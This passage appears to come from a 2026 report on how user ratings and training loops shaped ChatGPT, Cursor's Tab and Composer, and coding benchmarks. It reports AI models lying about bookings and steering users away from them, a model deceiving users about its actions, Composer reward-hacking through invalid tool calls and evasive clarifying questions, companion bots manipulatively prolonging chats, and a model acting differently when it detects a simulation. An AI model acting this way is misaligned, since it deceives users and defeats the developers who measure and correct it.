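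Two attempted fixes worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75 percent of the training data, improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

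Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The changes Meta measured with real users were much milder, but Meta was also training for helpfulness and safety. In the basic version of the simulated experiment, ratings were the only reward, so it is best read as evidence of what ratings favor on their own.

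### Whether the loop favors initiative

A chatbot that ends every answer by offering to do something else is showing initiative, even though it waits for the user to agree. The most direct measurement suggests that user ratings can select against this behavior. Both of Meta's heart-trained versions ended their responses with a follow-up question, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often as the baseline did. Users tended to leave hearts as they ended a conversation, so training favored responses that ended it. In one example, the baseline responded to a user's greeting with a greeting and an offer to help, while the heart-trained version said goodbye.

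HH reportedly had the opposite fault, probably because OpenAI and Meta were selecting on different measures. Selecting for hearts favors conversations that end pleasantly, while selecting for daily return favors whatever gives people a reason to come back, much as YouTube's session metric favored videos that led to more viewing. This explanation is untested, and the claim that HH prolonged conversations is based on its testers' impressions.

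Other research shows which messages a metric that rewards longer conversations might favor. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) compared similar chatbot responses with and without questions that expressed curiosity. Users generally engaged more after responses with such questions, though the results varied between datasets. In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50 percent longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may prompt such messages. A company that kept whichever version had the longest conversations could still end up with more of these messages.

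AI models differ widely in how often they offer to do related work the user didn't request. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a March 2026 blog post, counted such offers in 864 answers from eight models. Another AI model classified most of the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made offers in 6 percent of its answers, three Claude models in 16 to 18 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in 71 percent. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Chat, made them in only 19 percent. The models had no system prompt, so the behavior came from training, but the counts cannot show whether user ratings caused it. The evidence that ChatGPT began making many more offers in early 2025 is anecdotal, such as *Continuation prompt strategy*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum about follow-up suggestions in almost every response.

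An offer can save the user some typing or simply prolong the conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for AI behavior, counts a tactic as undesirable if it extends a conversation beyond what the user asked for, for example by withholding information that the assistant could give at once. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that companion chatbots prolonged conversations with users who were trying to leave, using lines like "Before you go, I want to say one more thing."

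ChatGPT users complained about similar teasers in early 2026. On March 3, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a model with fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and credited user feedback. On March 16, OpenAI updated the model to cut phrases such as "You'll never believe…", according to a copy of its release notes in *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring*. The blog post's author found no teasers in the 864 answers, or in 450 more to a question that had often produced them on ChatGPT's website. The teasers also seemed to appear and disappear in several models at once. The author concluded that a change to the system prompt had probably caused them. If so, they came from an edited instruction that had a larger effect than intended, rather than from training on ratings.

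Clarifying questions are a different kind of initiative because they delay an answer to improve it. Rating a single message may undervalue them, since the benefit comes only in the next one. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research linking the quality of such questions to users' engagement and satisfaction. For its user study, two researchers screened 54 candidate questions to find 18 whose answers could change the assistant's recommendation. A chatbot that learned only to ask more often would not necessarily ask questions of that kind.

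### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The new model was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many users found it cold and protested on X under #keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, until OpenAI retired it on February 13, 2026.

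The protesters mostly wanted to keep GPT-4o's manner and their history with it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found attachment to the model in about 27 percent of 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest, and reliance on it for work in about 13 percent. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) draws on 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its responses, and 29 percent users' rights. None of Wu's main categories concerns how much the model did without being asked.

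These users were also unusually committed. Wu's posts came from only 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each. By early 2026, just 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI figures reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune. That would be about 800,000 people if the base was the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025. The share understates the model's appeal, since by then people had to pay for it and select it themselves. The trait that attracted GPT-4o's users also helped it survive, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. One researcher, cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), considered the attachment itself a safety concern for this reason.

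OpenAI faced pressure beyond the protest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That month Altman also announced that ChatGPT could act like a friend again. Customers can now choose its personality.

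GPT-4o remained available to outside developers after it left ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But Wu points out that the newest fixed version they can use dates from November 2024. On February 17, 2026, four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI ended developers' access to the later version that ChatGPT had used.

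## ChatGPT from 2022 to 2026: from answering questions to acting unprompted

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, it could only answer messages. Since December 2, 2026, anyone who pays $20 a month can have a "dot", an agent inside ChatGPT that works day and night on its own computer and starts some tasks without being asked.

OpenAI set out to build agents long before it had any users. In June 2016, it published technical goals that included an agent able to carry out a complex task described in language and ask for clarification if the task was ambiguous. ChatGPT's move toward agents was therefore deliberate, though GPT-4o's flattery may have been an accident. Usage, costs and competitors still affected when each step came, who got it first, how much they paid and which features were on by default.

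### The releases and OpenAI's reasons

The table lists the main steps. Plus is the $20 subscription. Pro cost $200 a month in 2025 and now starts at $100.

| Date | Release | What ChatGPT could newly do on its own | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | ChatGPT | Nothing beyond answering | Everyone, free |
| Mar 2023 | Plugins, including a code interpreter | Decide when to call an outside service or run a program | Small test group |
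| Feb 2024 | Memory | Choose facts about a user to keep for later chats | Some free and Plus users |
| Jan 2025 | Tasks | Carry out a request later, at a set time | Plus, Pro, Team |
| Jan 2025 | Operator | Click and type its way through websites | Pro, US only |
| Feb 2025 | Deep research | Search and read for up to 30 minutes, choosing its own sources | Pro |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Mix browsing, research and code in one task | Pro, Plus, Team |
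| Sept 2025 | Pulse | Research topics overnight that the user had not requested | Pro, on phones |
| Apr 2026 | Workspace agents | Keep a team's work going while its members are away | Organizations |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Stay with a project for hours and schedule its own tasks | All plans, on desktop |
| Aug 2026 | Triggered tasks | Start work when an email or Slack message arrives | Plus, Pro |
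| Sept 2026 | Dots | Find and start tasks by itself | Pro, Business Premium, Enterprise |

OpenAI gave a different reason for nearly every step. It released the first ChatGPT to get feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses, and introduced plugins partly because users had been asking for them. It presented memory as a way to save people from repeating themselves. It described deep research as a step toward artificial general intelligence, arguing that a system must be able to synthesize existing knowledge before it can create new knowledge.

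Operator was the first release that could do much outside the chat window, so OpenAI restricted it. It handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, and asked before placing an order. OpenAI's typical example was buying groceries, and its partners included DoorDash, Instacart and Uber, according to 爱范儿's *AI 打车，拿到“大结果”了吗？* (2026), an analysis of AI ride-hailing from a Chinese technology site.

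OpenAI said it combined Operator and deep research into ChatGPT agent because many of the requests people made to Operator were better suited to deep research. More than a year before Dots, Isa Fulford, a member of the team, told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital that users still had to start every task, but that in future the agent "should also be doing things for you without you having to even ask."

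Pulse followed two months later. It chose topics from a user's chats, memory and connected apps, and presented what it found each morning. Pulse acted unprompted but had very little power, because it could only show people information.

### From office agents to Dots

OpenAI next gave its agents more time to work alone. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes shared agents that run on Codex, the company's coding agent, and prepare reports or respond to messages in the cloud. People had also been using Codex for more than software, and OpenAI then built it into ChatGPT Work, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026). This is the clearest case of selection in ChatGPT's history, because customers who used a fairly autonomous programming tool for office work showed OpenAI what to copy into its main product.

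But OpenAI had already set itself the goal of building a personal agent, and usage helped it find a way to do so. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's core products, as saying that the company wanted to build "your own personal agent" for both private life and work.

ChatGPT Work can run for hours across a person's apps and files, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. SiliconANGLE reports that organizations can also decide in advance which sensitive actions it may take. One such decision can replace hundreds of separate approvals, so the system can act and then report instead of waiting for approval each time.

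On August 25, 2026, OpenAI let Plus and Pro users create tasks that start when something happens in another app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) gives the example of drafting next steps after a client shares feedback in Slack. Once the user has written the rule, the client's message starts the work. Free users could schedule up to three tasks, each running at most once a day, but could not create tasks that start in response to events. From the same day, ChatGPT Work could also use some websites that require a login, though it still had to ask before completing a reservation or payment.

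OpenAI released dots on September 29, calling them "always-on agents built to handle everything" in *Introducing dots*. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). In the Japanese version of the launch post, *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI says a dot's real value comes when it delivers finished work before the user has thought of asking for it.

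A dot is supposed to contact its user only when something needs attention. It asks before changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software, and users can add their own rules, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices, without being asked, that a TV its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It looks up the store's price-match policy, then waits for the user's approval before starting a refund request.

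The journalist Casey Newton tried a dot for his newsletter, Platformer. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarizes his report, the dot declined a radio show's request because it conflicted with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, and helped fill out an insurance form after finding the lease and checking city websites.

### What costs and early users determined

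Dots were expensive at first largely because of computing costs. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI limited them to Pro because they needed a lot of computing power and because a small rollout would help everyone learn how people used them. In November, Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, said that reaching a mass audience would take a breakthrough in efficiency.

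OpenAI announced that breakthrough within a month. It had begun sending dots' tasks to cheaper models, and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, cost about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder tasks in OpenAI's own test of everyday errands. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly expected to burn $45 billion in cash that year and was struggling to raise $20 billion. With finances like that, OpenAI couldn't easily give every subscriber an agent that never stops working. Once the agents were cheaper to run, Plus subscribers got dots at no extra cost.

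OpenAI also credited Pro users with helping it make Dots more reliable and capable. It then tested Dots on selected Plus accounts in November, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). Starting with the most eager customers is common, but it biases the test. People who pay at least $100 a month for ChatGPT are probably more willing than most to let an agent act freely in their inbox, so a design that suits them may be too independent for everyone else.

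OpenAI set the defaults, and it did not always choose the more autonomous option. It turned dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise. But it left Computer History, a feature that records what people do in other apps, off by default, and it set ChatGPT to ask before sending anything through Apple Messages. It also scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before the Dots launch, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done.

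OpenAI came closer to automatic selection in August, when it began ranking plugins by whether people kept using them after installation. This measure could favor autonomy, though only indirectly. If OpenAI counts use by scheduled tasks, a plugin that an agent calls every night will look popular even if the person who installed it has forgotten about it.

### Instinct, Muse and the race for personal agents

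*Qui pilote les agents ?* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that before OpenAI offered a personal agent, people in Silicon Valley had spent months delegating chores to Instinct, a startup's agent that users reach by text message, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, in February 2026 to work on personal agents.

Meta launched Muse on September 8, and it soon topped Apple's download chart. In *Get An Agent Who Works For You*, Battelle (2026) calls Muse a copy of OpenClaw and links to a TechCrunch report that Meta admits the likeness is no coincidence. This was the kind of imitation Alchian described. Meta, which has billions of users, brought to the public a design that one developer had released for enthusiasts.

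Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is fast growth, but the figure counts accounts rather than completed tasks. Muse was also free, and Meta had promoted it heavily. Zuckerberg plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, which gives Meta a reason to want an agent that buys things. OpenAI sells subscriptions, so it needs agents that people will keep paying for, although Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday."

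Muse more likely affected how urgently OpenAI finished and promoted Dots than whether it built the product, although Guillaud describes Dots as OpenAI's response to Muse. The two launches were only three weeks apart, which is too short a time to build such a product. Fulford had described the plan in 2025, and OpenAI unveiled Dots at an annual event. One employee told Forlini that teams had worked long hours before the event, and that OpenAI had held back most major launches for two weeks to release everything together.

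Competition over the quality of answers had slowed the same plan a year earlier. In December 2025, as Google's Gemini 3 gained ground, Altman declared a "code red" and postponed work on Pulse and on agents for shopping and health, The Wall Street Journal reported. He wanted staff to improve ChatGPT's everyday performance first. Competition from popular agents, by contrast, gave OpenAI a reason to hurry.

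Other companies can also keep agents out. Amazon quickly blocked Muse, while Shopify integrated it. Battelle says companies resist agents because agents ignore advertisements meant for people and are very good at finding low prices. Amazon also has its own shopping agent, which it can steer toward products it wants to promote.

### How little the agents bought

The companies that would have fulfilled many of these purchases reported almost none. On Uber's earnings call of November 4, chief financial officer Balaji Krishnamurthy told analysts that outside agents had booked four rides and about 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween. Uber handled 320 million rides and deliveries that week, so agents accounted for fewer than two in a million. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*, collected this and similar statements from two other companies:

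- DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said on October 29 that agents had produced "maybe several hundred orders in total" since they gained access. DoorDash handled nearly a billion orders in the third quarter alone, according to Cross (2026), in *DoorDash AI Agent Orders Total Several Hundred*.
- Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said on November 5 that agents made "a very non-material number" of its nearly half a million daily bookings.

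Even if Muse had placed every one of Uber's agent orders, that would be about one order that week for every 20,000 Muse accounts.

Uber counted only orders that came through other companies' assistants and did not disclose how many people tried and gave up, as 爱范儿 points out. Some assistants also send the customer to Uber's app for the final booking, so even the four rides may not have been fully autonomous. Muse and Dots were less than two months old, and Dots still required one of the more expensive plans. The three companies also have an interest in the matter, since customers who order through Muse may stop opening their apps.

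But novelty can't be the whole explanation. DoorDash had already told investors in August that agents had yet to make a difference, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Says Agentic Traffic Is Low, but AI Gains Are Not* (2026). The best evidence of rapid growth comes from the payments company Stripe, which reported that agents' purchases through its Link service rose 38-fold in a month. But Stripe gave no absolute numbers, as Brodzinski (2026) complains in *An AI Agent Is Not Your Next Customer*, so the total may still be very small.

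### Which tasks people want to hand over

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, attributed the low numbers to how little time an agent can save. Customers take a median of 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order from Uber Eats. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, 90 seconds is worth 75 cents. If the agent gets a $25 meal wrong more than 3 percent of the time and the customer can't get a refund, delegating loses money on average, even before counting the time spent telling the agent what to order.

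Travel takes far longer to arrange, but Chesky told analysts that 80 percent of travelers like researching their trips, and that they want to look at photos and decide with their companions. Brodzinski doubts that enjoyment explains much, since hardly anyone enjoys ordering a taxi. He thinks people allow agents less autonomy as the stakes rise, and that they will let an agent post on an anonymous account long before they trust it with a credit card.

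The delivery companies have had more success with AI that leaves the purchase to the customer. Uber's Cart Assistance turns a photo of a handwritten grocery list into a full basket, and Khosrowshahi said these baskets are roughly twice the average size. Baskets from DoorDash's assistant are worth nearly 50 percent more than orders made without AI. People with long shopping lists may be more likely to use these features, so the AI may not have caused the difference. Still, customers were willing to let AI fill their baskets while they decided whether to buy.

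None of this measures demand for the other things OpenAI advertises, such as watching for a rise in an internet bill, filling out passport renewal forms or searching several websites for an apartment. These chores are slow, few people enjoy them, and an agent can do much of the work before it spends any money. The spread of Codex into office work suggests that people will hand over long tasks when they can inspect the result before using it. Programmers can do this especially well because they can run tests on an agent's code and undo its changes if the tests fail.

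## Cursor: training a coding assistant on its users' reactions

When a programmer keeps, rewrites or deletes code that an AI system wrote, the editor can record that reaction and the developer can train on it. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, has described how it does this for two of its models. Tab suggests the programmer's next edit. Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code throughout a project. Cursor can release a retrained version of either model to users several times a day. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the editor Grok Build (Smith, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, 2026).

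### When Tab should make a suggestion

Cursor's Tab feature runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Programmers don't ask for Tab's suggestions, so each one is a small act of initiative, and a wrong one is distracting. Sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer will do next, and then it should show nothing.

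In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, handled this problem with a filter. A small separate model used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the last suggestion, to score each moment, and Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15 percent. Cursor used reinforcement learning so that Tab itself would stop producing bad suggestions. In Cursor's simplified example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0.

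If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for making it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does better by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25 percent. The average reward is 0.15 when *p* is 40 percent and −0.15 when *p* is 10 percent.

The same reasoning works for any reward *a* and penalty *b*. A suggestion earns *ap* − *b*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). Doubling both *a* and *b* doesn't change this threshold, because it depends only on their ratio. In the table, the reward stays at 0.75 and the penalty varies. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the chance of acceptance is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent.

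| Penalty for a rejected suggestion | Minimum chance of acceptance | Share of moments with a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 6.25% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.25 | 75% | 25% |

An engineer can therefore make the assistant offer suggestions more or less often by changing one number. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to make more suggestions.

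*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar threshold from the programmer's time. The programmer spends time waiting for a suggestion and checking it. Accepting it saves the difference between the time needed to write the code and the time needed to fix the suggestion. To be worth showing, a suggestion's chance of acceptance must exceed the time spent divided by the time saved. If waiting and checking take 5 seconds, writing takes 30 and fixing takes 10, the threshold is 5/20, or 25 percent. If writing takes only 15 seconds, the threshold rises to 5/5, or 100 percent, and no suggestion is worth showing.

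The best threshold therefore changes from moment to moment, and the editor can't record everything that affects it. In a study of 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues predicted with 62 percent accuracy whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, using only the editor's records. Accuracy rose to 84 percent when they also knew what the programmer had been doing, such as thinking or reading documentation.

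Cursor trains Tab on users' reactions to the current version of the model, so it has to release each update before it can compute the next. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253, so rejections would fall from 750 to about 537. Selection reduced the model's initiative here because Cursor's engineers had penalized unwanted suggestions.

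### What Copilot's metrics favored

Acceptance alone is a poor target. Mozannar and colleagues warned that rewarding it can favor fragments over complete pieces of code. GitHub describes a similar problem in *The road to better completions*. It had optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions, so it also began counting the characters that programmers accepted and kept. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then erred in the other direction by padding its code with comments, and GitHub added a penalty for those.

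Copilot's "next edit suggestions", launched in February 2025, do a job similar to Tab's. GitHub measured each new release against the one already in use:

| Change in | April 2025 release | May 2025 release | November 2025 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +17.9% | −18.8% | −24.5% |
| Rate at which users accepted suggestions | +10.0% | +23.2% | +26.5% |
| Rate at which users hid suggestions | −17.5% | −20.0% | −25.6% |

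The April release was more active and did better on every measure of approval, so those figures gave no reason for restraint. In May, GitHub made the model offer suggestions less readily because some developers complained that it made too many, though others wanted it to be more assertive.

GitHub later extended the feature to edits far from the programmer's cursor. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) reports that staff found an early model jumped to distant code too often, because its training data contained too few examples in which it should not jump. After the team added more of these examples, an A/B test showed a 23 percent increase in code written with the feature. A team that looked only at the amount of code could have shipped this version, but users rejected the distant suggestions more often than ordinary ones. The team then used reinforcement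 learning to penalize unnecessary jumps, and rejections fell while the amount of code rose.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer can do much more than Tab, so more kinds of behavior are open to selection. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from users' sessions with the current version and converts users' reactions into rewards.
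2. It adjusts the model's weights according to those rewards.
3. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
4. If the checkpoint does not do significantly worse, Cursor releases it and starts collecting reactions again.

Cursor trains on real sessions partly because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*: the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation, and then behaves differently.

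In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the live training increased the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code by 2.28 percent. It cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent and waiting time by 10.3 percent. Cursor published no margins of error. The first two measures depend on people paying attention. An edit may stay because a programmer checked it and liked it, or because nobody read it, and unread edits will probably become more common as agents do more of the work. Both measures could then improve even if the code did not.

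Training on live reactions also produced two reward hacks. In the first, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls (faulty requests to read a file or run a command) on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded any example containing such a call, and discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor then began counting those calls as failures.

In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its score, but it lost nothing for code it didn't write. If a good edit earns 1, a bad one loses 1 and a question earns 0, the model does best by asking whenever its chance of success is below 50 percent, just as Tab does best by staying silent below its own threshold. Cursor wanted Tab to stay silent more often, but it didn't want Composer to stop writing code.

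Jackson and colleagues report that nothing in the reward reversed this incentive, and that the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor's engineers noticed the fall in their monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate was stable. They chose to make the agent more active again after selection had made it less active. A few engineers therefore decided roughly how readily the finished product acts, though someone who saw only that product might attribute this to user demand.

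Users might have corrected the problem eventually. Jackson and colleagues argue that people trying to get work done are harder to fool than a benchmark, so every attempted hack is in effect a bug report. But the reward had not reflected enough annoyance to stop the questions by the time the engineers noticed them.

There is also no agreement on how many questions an agent should ask. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. *CONTRA* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in programming, found that agents left to decide for themselves often fail to ask necessary questions. An older method, which asks when several draft programs behave differently, asks many unnecessary ones.

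Cursor has since added more deliberate controls. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company tests whether the model edits code when it should only answer a question, how it interprets vague requests, and how it responds to interruptions by the user. Cursor also adds rewards and penalties by hand when training produces unwanted behavior, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments.

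One of these penalties affects how long Composer works. It is ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*)), where *x* measures effort by combining the text, tool calls and turns the model uses, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, the next 5 add another 2, and the next 7 add another 2. Each extra unit adds less as a task goes on, which encourages the model to finish easy requests quickly but keep working on hard ones.

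### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

Users usually react within an hour when Composer suggests an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and get feedback only every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result rather than a single edit.

But it will arrive more slowly. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a checkpoint every five hours, the version that did the work will be out of date before anyone judges the work. Training on reactions to old versions makes Cursor more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen the cycle for this reason, after working to shorten it.

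A single verdict on a long task is also hard to interpret. If an agent takes 300 actions and the user dislikes the result, the verdict doesn't show which actions were at fault. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on. One such mistake among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor now inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act without the hint as it would have acted with it. The company chooses which behaviors to correct this way, so its own preferences may matter more as users' verdicts become rarer.

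Developers can also use predictions where user feedback is missing. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a model to judge coding sessions using 24 features of the agent's behavior plus whatever human feedback was available. On test problems where the choice between attempts mattered, picking the best of eight with this critic beat picking at random by 15.9 points. The critic's score is still a proxy, like YouTube's predicted survey answers. Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, because a stronger model finds more gaps between the reward and what people want.

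### Whose sessions become training data

Cursor's terms determine which users take part in this selection. Cursor may train on a user's code, prompts and actions in the editor only if the user has turned Privacy Mode off, according to the clauses archived by ConductAtlas. Cursor's *Privacy and data* states that the mode is on by default for teams, while individuals use a switch in the settings. More than half of users had Privacy Mode on, according to Cursor's security page as quoted in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*.

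The reactions used to train Composer therefore come from a minority of users, probably including few large companies. Someone building a weekend project may be happy with an agent that rewrites ten files without asking, but engineers at a bank, who get the same model, may not be.

Other coding tools differ mainly in what happens if the user does nothing:

- **GitHub Copilot** has trained on sessions from its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans since April 24, 2026, unless users opt out. It excludes Business and Enterprise customers, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).
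- **Devin**, Cognition's coding agent, comes under a company policy that allows training on users' content "depending on the terms that apply" (Cognition's *Privacy Policy*).
- **Zed**, a code editor, keeps and trains on a conversation only if the user opts in by rating it, according to Zed.

Zed's rule probably yields much less data, and only from people who submit ratings. Opt-out rules capture more of users' ordinary behavior, but many of those users may not know that their activity is used for training.

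SpaceX's purchase of Cursor made these terms more important. *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) reports that the deal cost $60 billion. Before it closed, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, using the companies' "combined data and training techniques." The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports an internal inquiry that began while Cursor was developing Grok Bot, SpaceX's personal agent. Cursor's Privacy Mode protects code in the editor, but Grok Bot has separate data flows.

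SpaceXAI had trouble with an earlier coding tool, also called Grok Build. In one test, the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The company turned off data retention by default on July 12 and promised to delete the coding data it had kept, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). In August, Cursor launched Origin, a code-hosting service that was on by default for paying customers but had no published data terms, as Constantin found in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (2026).

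### Whether a lead in data grows

If better models attract more users, and more users supply better training data, a small lead could keep growing. Some evidence supports parts of this loop. GitHub reports that adding Microsoft employees' sessions to its training data raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. The Qwen team gained 13.3 percentage points on a private benchmark by training on users' feedback. Cursor's A/B tests show that training on users' live reactions can improve a model that is already good.

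But more data brings diminishing returns. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a company with four times as many users measures their preferences with half the random error. Data quality can also matter more than volume. GitHub got better models from a small, carefully collected set of editing sessions than from a larger, less curated one. It then tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 without finding one good enough to replace its May release.

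Live feedback also accounts for only part of Composer's ability. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the computing company Fireworks, Cassano's partner on the project, called live training the "cherry on top." Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench, and further training on code and reinforcement learning in simulated sessions raised the score to 61.3, compared with 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In a simulation, Cursor can run the same task many times and compare the results, while a real user gives Composer one attempt and may leave if it goes badly.

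Old reactions also lose value, because this kind of training works best with responses to the current model. A lead therefore depends more on current users than on stored past sessions, and users can leave. Cursor (2026) emphasized SpaceX's computing power when it announced the sale, which suggests that data alone had not been enough. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed a cutoff date of November 12. Programmers who had chosen Cursor for those models would have a reason to switch, and if they left, Cursor would lose their reactions too.

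## SWE-bench and METR's time horizon: benchmarks that became targets

Developers need a way to compare coding models before users have reacted to them, so Cursor built CursorBench. The industry's two best-known measures are public. SWE-bench is a set of real software problems. The time horizon, which the nonprofit METR calculates for new AI models, is the length of task a model can complete. Both measure how much a model can finish without help. Whether they also lead developers to build more independent systems depends on how developers use the scores.

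### How SWE-bench scores a fix

*SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each was a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) that programmers had already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of the problems, or about 45.

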